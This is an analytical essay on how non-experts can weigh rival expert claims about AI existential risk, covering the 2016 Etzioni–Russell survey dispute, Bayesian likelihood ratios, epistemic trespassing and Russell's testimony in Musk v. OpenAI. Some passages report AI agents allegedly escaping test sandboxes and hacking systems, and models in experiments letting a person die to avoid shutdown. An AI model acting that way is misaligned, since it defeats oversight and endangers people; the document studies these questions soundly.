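# How much weight to give a leading researcher and a non-profit's director when they speak about future AI risk

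## The problem of choosing between two experts

Public warnings and reassurances about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) come from university scientists, company staff, executives, forecasters and the heads of non-profit organisations. Most people who hear them cannot check the technical claims, yet voters, legislators, donors and journalists still have to decide whose claims to give more weight. Philosophers call this the novice/two-expert problem, in which a layperson who cannot judge the subject directly must choose between two experts who disagree.

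The gravest claims concern existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's power over its future. Many forecasts also depend on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Speakers define both terms differently. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, takes existential risk to mean wiping out humanity. He has also argued at times that something like AGI may already exist, so a forecast of AGI means little until the speaker explains what would count as AGI.

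*The AI Regulation Debate* (TVW, 2026), broadcast in Washington State in November 2026, included a typical disagreement. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, warned that superintelligent AI built with current methods "would go catastrophically wrong". Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that fears of an unstoppable AI takeover are overblown and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger. In a better-documented dispute ten years earlier, the head of a non-profit was the one who offered reassurance.

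### The 2016 exchange

On 20 September 2016, *MIT Technology Review* published an article by Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), arguing that experts do not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Ai2 is a non-profit research institute in Seattle. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it in 2014, according to Ai2's *About us*, and also funded it. Ai2's *The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence to Pursue Common Sense for AI* (2018) reports that he committed $125 million over three years, and Inside Philanthropy's *What's Behind Paul Allen's Big New Give for Artificial Intelligence?* says this doubled the lab's budget.

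Etzioni was answering Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out how such a machine could go badly wrong. Etzioni complained that Bostrom's main data on timing came from surveys of AI researchers, and then ran a survey of his own. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March 2016 the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, sent an anonymous form to 193 of its Fellows, a title it gives for sustained contributions to the field. The form held one question. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when we would achieve it. Eighty Fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. (The head counts below follow from the percentages.)

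| Answer | Share | Respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of the people who should really know see a threat.

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the 80 survey respondents. He had ticked "more than 25 years", but he thought the danger serious enough to work on straight away. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni had asked only when superintelligence would arrive and had then drawn a conclusion about danger from the answers. By the same reasoning, they wrote, we should ignore the catastrophic risks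 of climate change. They added that the headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts think superintelligence inevitable.

This objection is correct, and other evidence supports it. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, researchers who expect advanced AI soon are only modestly more likely to rate it as very risky. In 2016, for example, Russell thought superintelligence was both distant and dangerous. Kaplan, in 2026, thinks AGI may already be here but puts extinction from AI on a par with an alien landing.

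Dafoe and Russell also argued that the rival survey had asked the right question. That survey, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), polled four groups in 2012 and 2013, one of them the 100 most-cited living AI authors. It asked when there would be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The most-cited authors' median answer was 2050. On Etzioni's form, "more than 25 years" began in 2041, so anyone who held that median view would have chosen that answer, and the two surveys hardly conflict on timing.

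Müller and Bostrom also asked about consequences. On average, the most-cited authors gave a 13% chance that the long-run effect on humanity would be "on balance bad" and an 8% chance that it would be "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". By Dafoe and Russell's count, more than half of them gave the two outcomes a combined chance of 15% or higher. This is evidence of concern, but it is weaker than their reply suggests. Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the top 100, but he and Müller had invited 100 and 29 answered.

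Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI Fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He maintained that scientists should use data to assess statements about AI risk and that his article had supplied some data. He did not address the objection about the 25-year answer. He wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining differences.

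One person can be both a researcher and a non-profit's director, so it would be wrong to treat this dispute as a scientist correcting a director. According to his University of Washington page, Etzioni is a professor emeritus with 100 papers that have each been cited more than 100 times. He is also an AAAI Fellow, according to Ai2's *Oren Etzioni*, and has been a partner in a venture capital firm since 2000. On the other side, Dafoe's field was political science, and the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, announced the reply as the work of its own research associate. Max Tegmark, whom Etzioni debated in 2026, is likewise both an MIT professor and, according to VICE's *The Divide Between People Who Hate and Love Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of the non-profit Future of Life Institute.

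### What a novice has to go on

The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave the problem its standard form in *Experts* (2001). He defines a novice as someone who either has no opinions on the subject or does not trust those opinions enough to use them in judging between the experts. An AI scientist who hears Etzioni and Russell can compare what they say with what she already knows, but a novice cannot.

Goldman compares a novice choosing between two experts to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but can find out whether each witness was at the scene and has good eyesight. Goldman asks whether a novice can run similar checks on people who claim expertise, and he finds five kinds of evidence, none of them easy to use: the arguments as the novice hears them, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people who are expert at judging expertise,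 the speakers' interests and biases, and their track records.

Expert arguments rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a novice cannot verify, as opposed to exoteric ones, which a novice can. The novice is also badly placed to judge how well the evidence supports the conclusion, but can still observe how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, Goldman thinks the novice may take that as a sign, though not a conclusive one, of the first expert's superior expertise. He warns that a polished debater can seem more expert than they are. Grundmann is more pessimistic in *Experts*, arguing that a quack may debate as well as a real expert, or better, and that a layperson cannot tell rhetoric from competence.

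The 2016 exchange contains some statements that a novice can judge and others that a novice can't. Nobody needs to know computer science to see that "more than 25 years" does not mean "harmless", so a novice can side with Dafoe and Russell on this point without trusting them. Their deeper disagreement with Etzioni is harder to judge. *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (University of Washington, 2014) reprints passages from a 2014 essay in which Etzioni argued that people who fear AI confuse intelligence with autonomy. He wrote that saying AI will start doing what it wants is like saying a calculator will start making its own calculations. The danger Dafoe and Russell describe does not depend on AI gaining that kind of autonomy. They think the risk comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives, with results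 that may be unpredictable and impossible to reverse. A novice can see that this responds to the calculator comparison, but can't judge whether future systems will resemble the calculator or the runaway optimiser, and experts may not be able to either.

A novice can also count how many experts take each side, but Goldman argues that numbers matter only if the experts are at least partly independent. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, a thousand of them add nothing to his word, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong. David Coady has objected to the independence condition. The novice also has to decide which experts to count, and can get a high or a low estimate of the risk by choosing them. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the average chance given to an existential catastrophe was 8% among the most-cited authors, 6% among members of a Greek association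 of AI researchers, 18% among people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 24% among participants in two AGI conferences. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted all three conferences.

Grundmann sees a circle here. To use agreement among experts, the novice must already know who the experts are.

Appraisals by other experts, such as degrees, professorships, prizes and fellowships, are meant to break that circle. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, since an institution certifies people who have mastered what it already regards as the field's methods and facts. Credentials also go out of date. Grundmann's example is Peter Duesberg, a famous virologist who later disputed that a virus causes AIDS. A further difficulty with AI is that an AAAI fellowship is good evidence that its holder has advanced AI research, but much weaker evidence that they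 know how machines more capable than any of today's would affect humanity. That question also draws on political science, economics and philosophy, and no institution awards a qualification in it that all sides accept.

A conflict of interest is a stake, financial or otherwise, that could sway a speaker's judgement or statements. Goldman considers it one of the easier things for a novice to learn about. He cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, versus 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. If only one expert has a conflict of interest, and the novice knows of no other difference between the two, the novice should trust the other expert more. Often both have one. Etzioni ran an institute that built AI and was a partner in a venture fund. Dafoe had a post at the institute of the man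 he was defending. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as a habit of exaggerating results to win funding, because other experts the novice might consult have it too.

That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can eventually check some statements that only experts can assess today. Few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. An expert who keeps making correct statements of this kind evidently has a method that the rest of us lack, and the novice can conclude this without understanding the method.

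Grundmann doubts that this helps much. He argues that many disciplines do not make predictions, and that laypeople cannot follow many of the tests in those that do. He advises them to trust science to select minimally competent people, as long as it is working properly, and then to follow the consensus among those people. This works for the causes of climate change but helps less with AI risk, where the selected people disagree.

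Etzioni's survey shows how slowly an expert's track record builds up. None of the 80 Fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, a period that ended in March 2026. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported. If Wang is right, the Fellows were only narrowly correct about the first ten years, and the 54 who said "more than 25 years" were far off. Even that would settle only the dates. Laypeople can never usefully check a prediction of human extinction, since nobody would be left to mark it correct, and each quiet year is compatible with a danger that still lies ahead.

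Novices now face the same difficulty. In *The Biggest AI Risk May Be the Rush to Regulate It*, the journalist Rikki Schlott recounts finding AI "entirely disorienting" and turning to two professors, Etzioni and Tegmark. They disagreed about whether an OpenAI system's breakout from its test environment in the summer of 2026 was rogue AI or human error. Etzioni (2026) reports in *Etzioni on AI* that both agreed that corporate self-regulation will not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

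### The likelihood ratio

Evidence from such different sources needs a common measure. The likelihood ratio supplies one. For a statement about AI risk it is

likelihood ratio = (probability of the statement if the danger is serious) ÷ (probability of the statement if the danger is small)

A ratio above 1 favours serious danger and a ratio below 1 favours small danger. A ratio of exactly 1 means that the speaker was equally likely to say it either way, so the statement is no evidence at all, however eminent the speaker. The listener then applies Bayes' rule, which University of Dundee's *3.11 Bayes' rule* gives in its odds form:

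odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) illustrates the arithmetic with a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the odds of sickness before the test are 1:4, a probability of 20%. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90 ÷ 30 = 3. Multiplying the initial odds by 3 gives 3:4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%. The positive result more than doubles the probability of sickness, but the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

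The same reasoning applies to a speaker as to a test. Suppose a scientist would issue a public warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were serious and 0.2 if it were small. (These numbers are invented; nobody has measured them for any real speaker.) The warning is three times as likely if the danger is serious, so it should multiply a listener's odds of serious danger by 3. A listener who began at even odds should move to 3:1, or 75%, and one who began at 1:99 should move to 3:99, or about 3%. They still disagree about AI, even though they gave the scientist the same weight. A reassurance lowers the odds in the same way. If the speaker would offer it with probability 0.2 under serious danger and 0.6 under small danger, it should divide the odds by 3. A speaker's interests change these probabilities, most simply when a salary depends on giving the same message whatever the truth.

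Goldman uses this ratio to prove his point about the guru. Once the novice knows that expert X believes a claim, the extra weight of expert Y's agreement is

(probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is true) ÷ (probability that Y agrees with X if the claim is false)

If Y blindly follows X, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and so is their ratio. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time in both cases, since 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Etzioni and Tegmark clearly do not follow each other, so their agreement that companies cannot regulate themselves deserves more weight than the same agreement between two colleagues from one institute.

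The ratio also shows where Etzioni's inference fails. It can compare any two rival hypotheses, in this case that a given Fellow sees a serious threat from superintelligence and that the Fellow sees none. "More than 25 years" is a natural answer under either hypothesis, and Russell, who sees a threat, gave it. The ratio for those 54 replies is therefore somewhere near 1. "Never" is better evidence, because a person who expects that superintelligence will never exist has little reason to fear it. Etzioni had decent evidence that the 20 Fellows who gave that answer, a quarter of his respondents, were not worried about superintelligence, but almost no evidence about the other 60.

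## Whether knowledge of present AI extends to systems not yet built

A warning counts as evidence only if the speaker has some way of telling a dangerous future from a safe one. AI researchers have studied existing systems, but the most serious warnings are about systems not yet built. Some of what researchers know probably applies to those systems too, and a listener can roughly estimate how much by examining each of a warning's claims separately.

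### The claims inside a warning

Geoffrey Hinton won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, the programs loosely modelled on brain cells that underlie today's AI. He has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). To reach that figure, he needs a view on how a loss of control would play out and how governments would respond, as well as knowledge of neural networks. Anyone who then calls for a law or a pause also needs a view on policy.

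| Claim | Fields that bear on it |
| --- | --- |
| How fast AI's capabilities will grow | Machine learning, chip engineering, economics |
| Whether methods of controlling AI will hold | Machine learning, AI safety research, computer security |
| Whether a failure of control would be catastrophic | Security studies, public health, infrastructure engineering |
| How governments and companies would respond | Political science, economics, history |
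| What policy follows | Law, economics, ethics |

The evidence for these claims is very uneven. There is plenty of data on past growth, such as test scores, chip production and spending, but it is hard to extrapolate. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that every route to better AI eventually runs into resource limits and the laws of physics (reported in *AI going rogue?*, a literature review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026). He pointed to slowing hardware growth, but he was writing before the advances of 2025 and 2026. A neural-network researcher can judge whether current methods have room to improve, but whether investors will keep paying for the chips is outside that expertise.

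Present systems are most informative about control. In November 2026 four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in a California court. In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped OpenAI's protected environments in July and hacked into another organisation's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. They also allege that agents acting without human direction got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs want an injunction, so they had reason to pick the worst cases, but they cite reports of these incidents from outlets such as the BBC and ABC News. If the reports are right, control methods already sometimes fail on systems much weaker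 than the ones people fear.

Nobody has comparable evidence about the consequences, because no escape of this kind has yet caused a catastrophe. People argue instead by analogy with pandemics, cyberattacks and industrial accidents. Hinton's career gives him no special knowledge of how well power grids or hospitals would hold up.

The evidence on how governments and companies will respond comes largely from models and history. A December 2025 report from RAND, an American research organisation, treated competition over AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). Each competitor does better by speeding up whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if everyone slowed down. RAND's analysts found that the incentive to accelerate persists until the competitors share an understanding of the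 risks and can coordinate on that basis. That conclusion depends on the pay-offs the analysts assumed. A computer scientist may have a good idea of how valuable AGI would be, but probably knows less than a diplomat about whether rivals could reach an agreement.

A listener could also accept everything Hinton believes about the danger and still oppose a pause. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives the example of nuclear power. After disasters such as Chernobyl, funding for nuclear research dried up, which arguably delayed safer reactor designs. Grossi suggests that a failed attempt to ban AI research might likewise leave people with outdated tools for controlling the AI that somebody builds anyway.

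### Epistemic trespassing

In a 2019 article in *Mind*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne used the term "epistemic trespassing" for experts making confident judgements in a field outside their expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a chemist with two Nobel Prizes who later promoted vitamin C as a treatment for diseases it does not cure. On Ballantyne's account, an expert has both the relevant evidence and the skill to assess it. Trespassers lack at least one of these, and may not notice because their judgement works so well in their own field.

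Ballantyne calls questions that belong to several fields "hybridized questions". The size of the existential risk from AI is clearly one of them, so an expert in a single field who confidently answers the whole question is trespassing on the other fields.

By this test, Hinton is an expert on the growth of capabilities, apart from the economics. His expertise nearly extends to control, though AI safety research has become a speciality with its own literature. The consequences, the response and the policy are far outside his field. In his defence, 10–20% is hardly a confident prediction of doom, since it makes survival much more likely. But the range is fairly precise, and it excludes both 1% and 50%. Hinton can also reply that everyone who judges this risk has to go beyond their own field, since a political scientist would have to rely on others about neural networks.

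That reply is fair, so listeners can't solve the problem by finding the one qualified person, but they can weigh each of a speaker's claims separately. Hinton's opinion on whether anyone understands what goes on inside a large neural network deserves a lot of weight. His opinion on whether companies would stop in time deserves about as much as that of any intelligent person who has followed the subject closely. The overall 10–20% estimate combines the two, so listeners should treat it as an informed guess and give it less weight than the best-supported judgement behind it.

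The same test applies to reassurances, though in principle they are easier to support from within one field. Extinction requires every step to go wrong, so confidence that a single step won't happen can be enough to rule it out. A machine-learning researcher who is 99% sure that AI will never become powerful enough to threaten humanity can put the risk at 1% or less without any view on politics. A researcher who warns of extinction has to judge every step, including those outside machine learning. In practice, though, 99% is a lot of confidence to have about the future of a technology. And a researcher who reassures people by saying that companies would obviously switch off a dangerous system is also making a claim outside their field.

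### Field's survey

AI experts disagree widely about the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, or "P(doom)" in slang. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the reasons for this disagreement. It contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with another computer scientist, Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero.

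Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (10%) took part. Most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme he belonged to. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and said how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety research. Field defined AGI for them as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

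Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. In the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", people tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off if they misbehave, and that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. They also tended to want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced AIs to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and gave safety research a higher priority. The clusters are loose. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was 0.25 or more, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, so many respondents must have held a mixture of both views.

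In Field's survey, 78% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (his table of results has 77%). This is weaker evidence of danger than it sounds. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are consistent, just as bridge engineers should be concerned about collapse even if the public worries about it too much.

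Many respondents knew little about AI safety research. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Similarly, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. (Field writes in his summary that 21% had heard of the term, which can't be right if 37% knew at least a little about it, as his table implies.) The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with such ideas.

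Field takes this to mean that many experts dismiss the danger because they haven't encountered the arguments for it. If so, their reassurances should count for less, because they would be speaking outside their expertise while still within their discipline, like a heart surgeon with firm opinions on kidney disease.

But the causation could run the other way. People who already fear AI read about the danger, take jobs in AI safety and pick up the vocabulary, while people who find the idea silly don't bother. Someone who thinks astrology is worthless probably can't explain what a rising sign is, but that ignorance doesn't make astrology more credible. Specialists also often know little about neighbouring fields. In the same survey, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a topic in university machine-learning courses, and the safety researchers knew less than their colleagues about such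 technical terms.

The survey doesn't show which of these readings is right, because Field measured knowledge and worry at the same time. His group of safety researchers is also tiny. Its average scores are all multiples of one seventh (1.86, 4.29, 3.57 and so on), which suggests seven people, most of them from one fellowship. A listener can better judge an individual speaker by what that person can explain. A sceptic who can explain instrumental convergence and say where the argument fails deserves more trust than one who has never heard of it. Likewise, somebody who warns of disaster should be able to explain how developers train a model.

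### The case against confident judgements

Some critics think that nobody has the relevant expertise. Insurers can price car insurance because there have been millions of accidents, but AI has never caused an extinction. Nobody can test a prediction of extinction in time to learn from the result, either. The critics add that people who make such predictions rarely state their assumptions.

Bareis and colleagues make the last point in detail. On 27 September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals, Scopus and Web of Science, for work on AI and existential risk. They found 233 items and narrowed them to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper. They report that many papers define AGI badly or not at all, and that some assume AI will become conscious without explaining how. Almost none discuss the chips, money and political conditions on which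 any future AI depends.

Bareis and colleagues are especially critical of the numbers in these papers. In one paper, two philosophers suggest that AI agents based on language models could bring the risk of an existential catastrophe down to about 0.05%. In another, a philosopher argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures make the work seem precise and its authors seem like "experts" to the public. They also observe that highly accomplished computer scientists, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, make some of the strongest claims about AI's threats and promises. This comes close to accusing those scientists of trespassing, but Bareis and colleagues raise it as a question about scientific authority and don't investigate it.

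The review establishes that weak arguments are common in one part of the literature. It acknowledges that the two databases leave out some publications and, apparently, some scientific views. Much technical work on AI safety appears first as preprints or conference papers, and a search from September 2024 can't include anything learned since. The method is also interpretive, so other readers might have judged the same 81 papers less harshly. And a bad argument for danger is not evidence of safety. When Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible paths, they too are judging technical matters outside their own field, technology assessment, which studies technology's place in society.

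In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against governments using estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory, or on personal judgement. There are no events similar to extinction by AI. Astronomers can use theory to predict an asteroid's path, but there is no equivalent theory for AI, whose effects depend on people as well as physics. That leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no evidence that anybody is good at judging events so rare and so far off. Forecasters improve through frequent feedback, which they can't get on this subject. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the resulting estimates as speculation "laundered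 through pseudo-quantification".

Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also argue that strict limits on AI would probably make existential risk worse. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they can be confident that a policy would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it. This is a good objection, because their strong case against treating 10% as a measurement also applies to 0%.

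### Replies to the critics

One reply is that researchers can study the mechanisms of a future disaster in current models. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who argued against Etzioni in 2016, made this argument when lawyers questioned him under oath on 2 December 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that he said it was very difficult to put a percentage on extinction, partly because nobody understands how these systems work, but that there was already qualitative evidence that AI systems rank their own existence above human lives and would let people die to avoid being switched off. According to the article, he may have been referring to experiments at Anthropic in which models let a person suffocate in a fictional scenario to avoid shutdown.

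Evidence of this kind has some value because it could have come out differently. If every model had accepted shutdown in every test, that would have supported the people who call AI a controllable tool. But a test in which the model must kill or be switched off shows only what the model does in that invented scenario. The same model may behave differently in ordinary use, and its successors may behave differently again, for better or worse. The incidents of 2026 partly address the doubt about ordinary use, since they took place outside any experiment, but they can't show how future models will behave. All of this evidence also concerns control, and doesn't bear on whether a failure of control would be catastrophic, which is where the critics' case is strongest.

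Another reply appeals to engineering. Engineers assess the safety of nuclear plants before anyone builds them. They list the ways in which an accident could happen, break each one down into events such as a stuck valve or a failed pump, look up how often such parts have failed elsewhere, and combine the rates. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne have proposed a model for AI that works in a similar way, and Grossi examines it. They put four barriers between humanity and destruction:

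- Scientific obstacles stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying us.

Destruction happens only if all four fail, so its probability is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. Suppose that somebody has no idea how good the barriers are and gives each an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed. The result is

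0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6.25%

Grossi then looks more closely at the fourth barrier. Some ways of policing AI would use other AI, and they work only if that AI has safe goals. By this stage of the calculation it doesn't, because the third barrier has already failed. If half of the possible methods are of this sort, the chance that the fourth barrier holds falls from 50% to 25%, and the total becomes

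0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.4%

Some other methods would depend on a ban on research, which has also failed by then. Allowing for those raises the total to 10.4%. The first figure and the last differ only because Grossi divided up the possibilities more finely, not because anyone learned anything new about AI.

Barriers that nobody has thought of lower the total further. If there is a fifth, unknown barrier with an even chance of holding, the total falls from 6.25% to about 3.1%. If there are four unknown barriers, each with the same chance, it falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that any figure people offer will depend on what they assume about the unknown.

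Nuclear engineers can partly prevent this kind of drift because they have failure records for valves and pumps, but AI researchers have no such records for the goals of machines more capable than people. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, also built an estimate step by step and arrived at 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI. He warned that his inputs were uncertain by several orders of magnitude and that averages mislead in such cases. The comparison with engineering therefore supports the method more than the results. Breaking the problem into steps helps two people see where they disagree, but a listener shouldn't rely on the final number.

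The critics' opponents can also rely on conditional judgements instead of numerical estimates. One such judgement is that the outcome could be catastrophic if companies build AI far more capable than people before anyone knows how to control it. A speaker can defend this without forecasting dates or politics, and so without straying as far outside their expertise. But it tells the listener less, because many people who think the danger is small would agree and add that the condition won't be met. Speakers would make the claim nearly as often whether the danger is large or small, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

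Other judgements depend on whether the risk exceeds a limit. A doctoral researcher commenting on the blog of Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, argues that people care about the probability of doom only as it relates to specific decisions. The researcher concludes that analysts should first work out how high the risk would have to be to change a decision. Russell made a similar argument under oath, saying that people would accept a risk closer to 1 in 100 million a year and that nothing he had heard from chief executives or other experts gave any reason to think the real risk was anywhere near that low.

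This argument holds even if the experts' estimates are far too high. Suppose that experts who speak of a 10% chance over the next decade are too pessimistic by a factor of a thousand. The risk would then be about 1 in 100,000 a year, still a thousand times Russell's limit. But the argument fails if the experts' figures contain no information at all, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Russell would then be arguing that developers bear the burden of proving their systems safe and haven't done so. Many people would agree with him, but expertise in computer science doesn't settle who should bear that burden or how much risk to accept in exchange for AI's benefits. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million doesn't account for those benefits.

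### Stuart Russell's evidence in Musk v. OpenAI

Russell gave those answers for a lawsuit in which a federal judge had to decide how much of this an expert could tell a jury. Elon Musk, who had helped found OpenAI as a non-profit, sued it, alleging that it had broken its charitable commitments in pursuit of profit. His lawyers hired Russell as an expert on AI safety.

OpenAI asked the court to exclude Stuart Russell, and its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" whose views were speculative and alarmist, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Decoder also reported a campaign group's complaint that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the same 2023 statement as Russell, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. A listener can ignore the lawyers' description of Russell, because lawyers who want to exclude a witness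 will call him alarmist whether or not he is right.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard the motion in Oakland on 13 March 2026, and the news site Local News Matters reported the exchange. OpenAI did not dispute Russell's academic credentials, and the judge said she would probably let him testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her at least to stop him from telling the jury that AGI could be an existential risk. The lawyer said Russell had put that risk at 1–3% a year over ten years with no scientific basis, and that jurors might start to fear for themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers offered no figure of their own and said Russell had cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed.

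An annual risk of 1–3% sounds small, but it adds up. To survive the decade, humanity has to survive each of its ten years, so

risk over ten years = 1 − (1 − annual risk)¹⁰

An annual risk of 1% comes to about 10% over ten years (1 − 0.99¹⁰), and 3% comes to about 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). Conversely, a ten-year risk of 10–25% is roughly 1–2.8% a year. The lawyer's figure may therefore just be the industry leaders' estimates spread over a decade. If so, someone assumed the ten-year period for those estimates that have no time limit. Axios gives none for Hinton's 10–20%.

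The sum assumes that the risk is the same every year for as long as humanity survives. That is odd for a technology that changes so fast, although a risk that started low and rose later could give a similar total. The sum also assumes that nobody learns anything as the years pass. If there were instead an even chance that the risk is 6% a year or zero, the first year's risk would still be 3%, but the risk over ten years would be 23% instead of 26%, because each year humanity survives makes it slightly more likely that there was never any danger.

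In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), Judge Gonzalez Rogers ruled on 25 March that Russell was qualified to speak about AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it. She rejected OpenAI's argument that his opinions were irrelevant. Of the four opinions he offered, she allowed his opinions that AI is a powerful and transformative technology, that it presents substantial risks without further progress in understanding and controlling it, and that companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite the risks. OpenAI had objected that the last of these rested only on Russell's say-so. By Ballantyne's standard, a computer scientist who testifies about incentives is at least near the edge of his expertise, but the judge found a sufficient basis in Russell's experience in the field, including his policy work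 and his part in founding an association for safe AI. She noted that he had also cited evidence of massive private investment.

She excluded the fourth opinion, that the risks could become catastrophic if nobody dealt with them adequately. OpenAI had called it "speculative and unreliable", but she gave narrower reasons. Russell had cited other people's probabilities of human extinction, and Musk's side confirmed at the hearing that Russell did not adopt them. An expert witness may not simply pass on what others have said out of court. She added that, to the extent the opinion relied on unsupported figures, the danger of unfairly prejudicing the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

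Musk's lawyers tried again on 30 April, after the trial had begun. NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that one of them, Steve Molo, told the judge that "we all could die because of AI". She still refused to let Russell discuss extinction or catastrophe, this time because the case was about whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) quotes her as saying, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

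The written ban rested mainly on where the figures came from and how they might affect a jury, and in April the judge defended it on grounds of relevance. The source of the figures bears on scientific reliability, but only on the reliability of borrowed numbers. The judge never ruled on whether extinction is a real possibility or whether scientists can study it, and according to NTD she said in April that there were risks, "sure". Anyone who cites the case as proof that a court found such warnings unscientific is overstating it.

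Her objection to borrowed figures also applies outside a courtroom. When Russell repeats someone else's 25% estimate, his own standing adds nothing to it unless he has checked how they arrived at it. Asked under oath about such an estimate from the economist Daron Acemoglu, Russell candidly said he didn't know where it came from, other than that it was Acemoglu's best guess.

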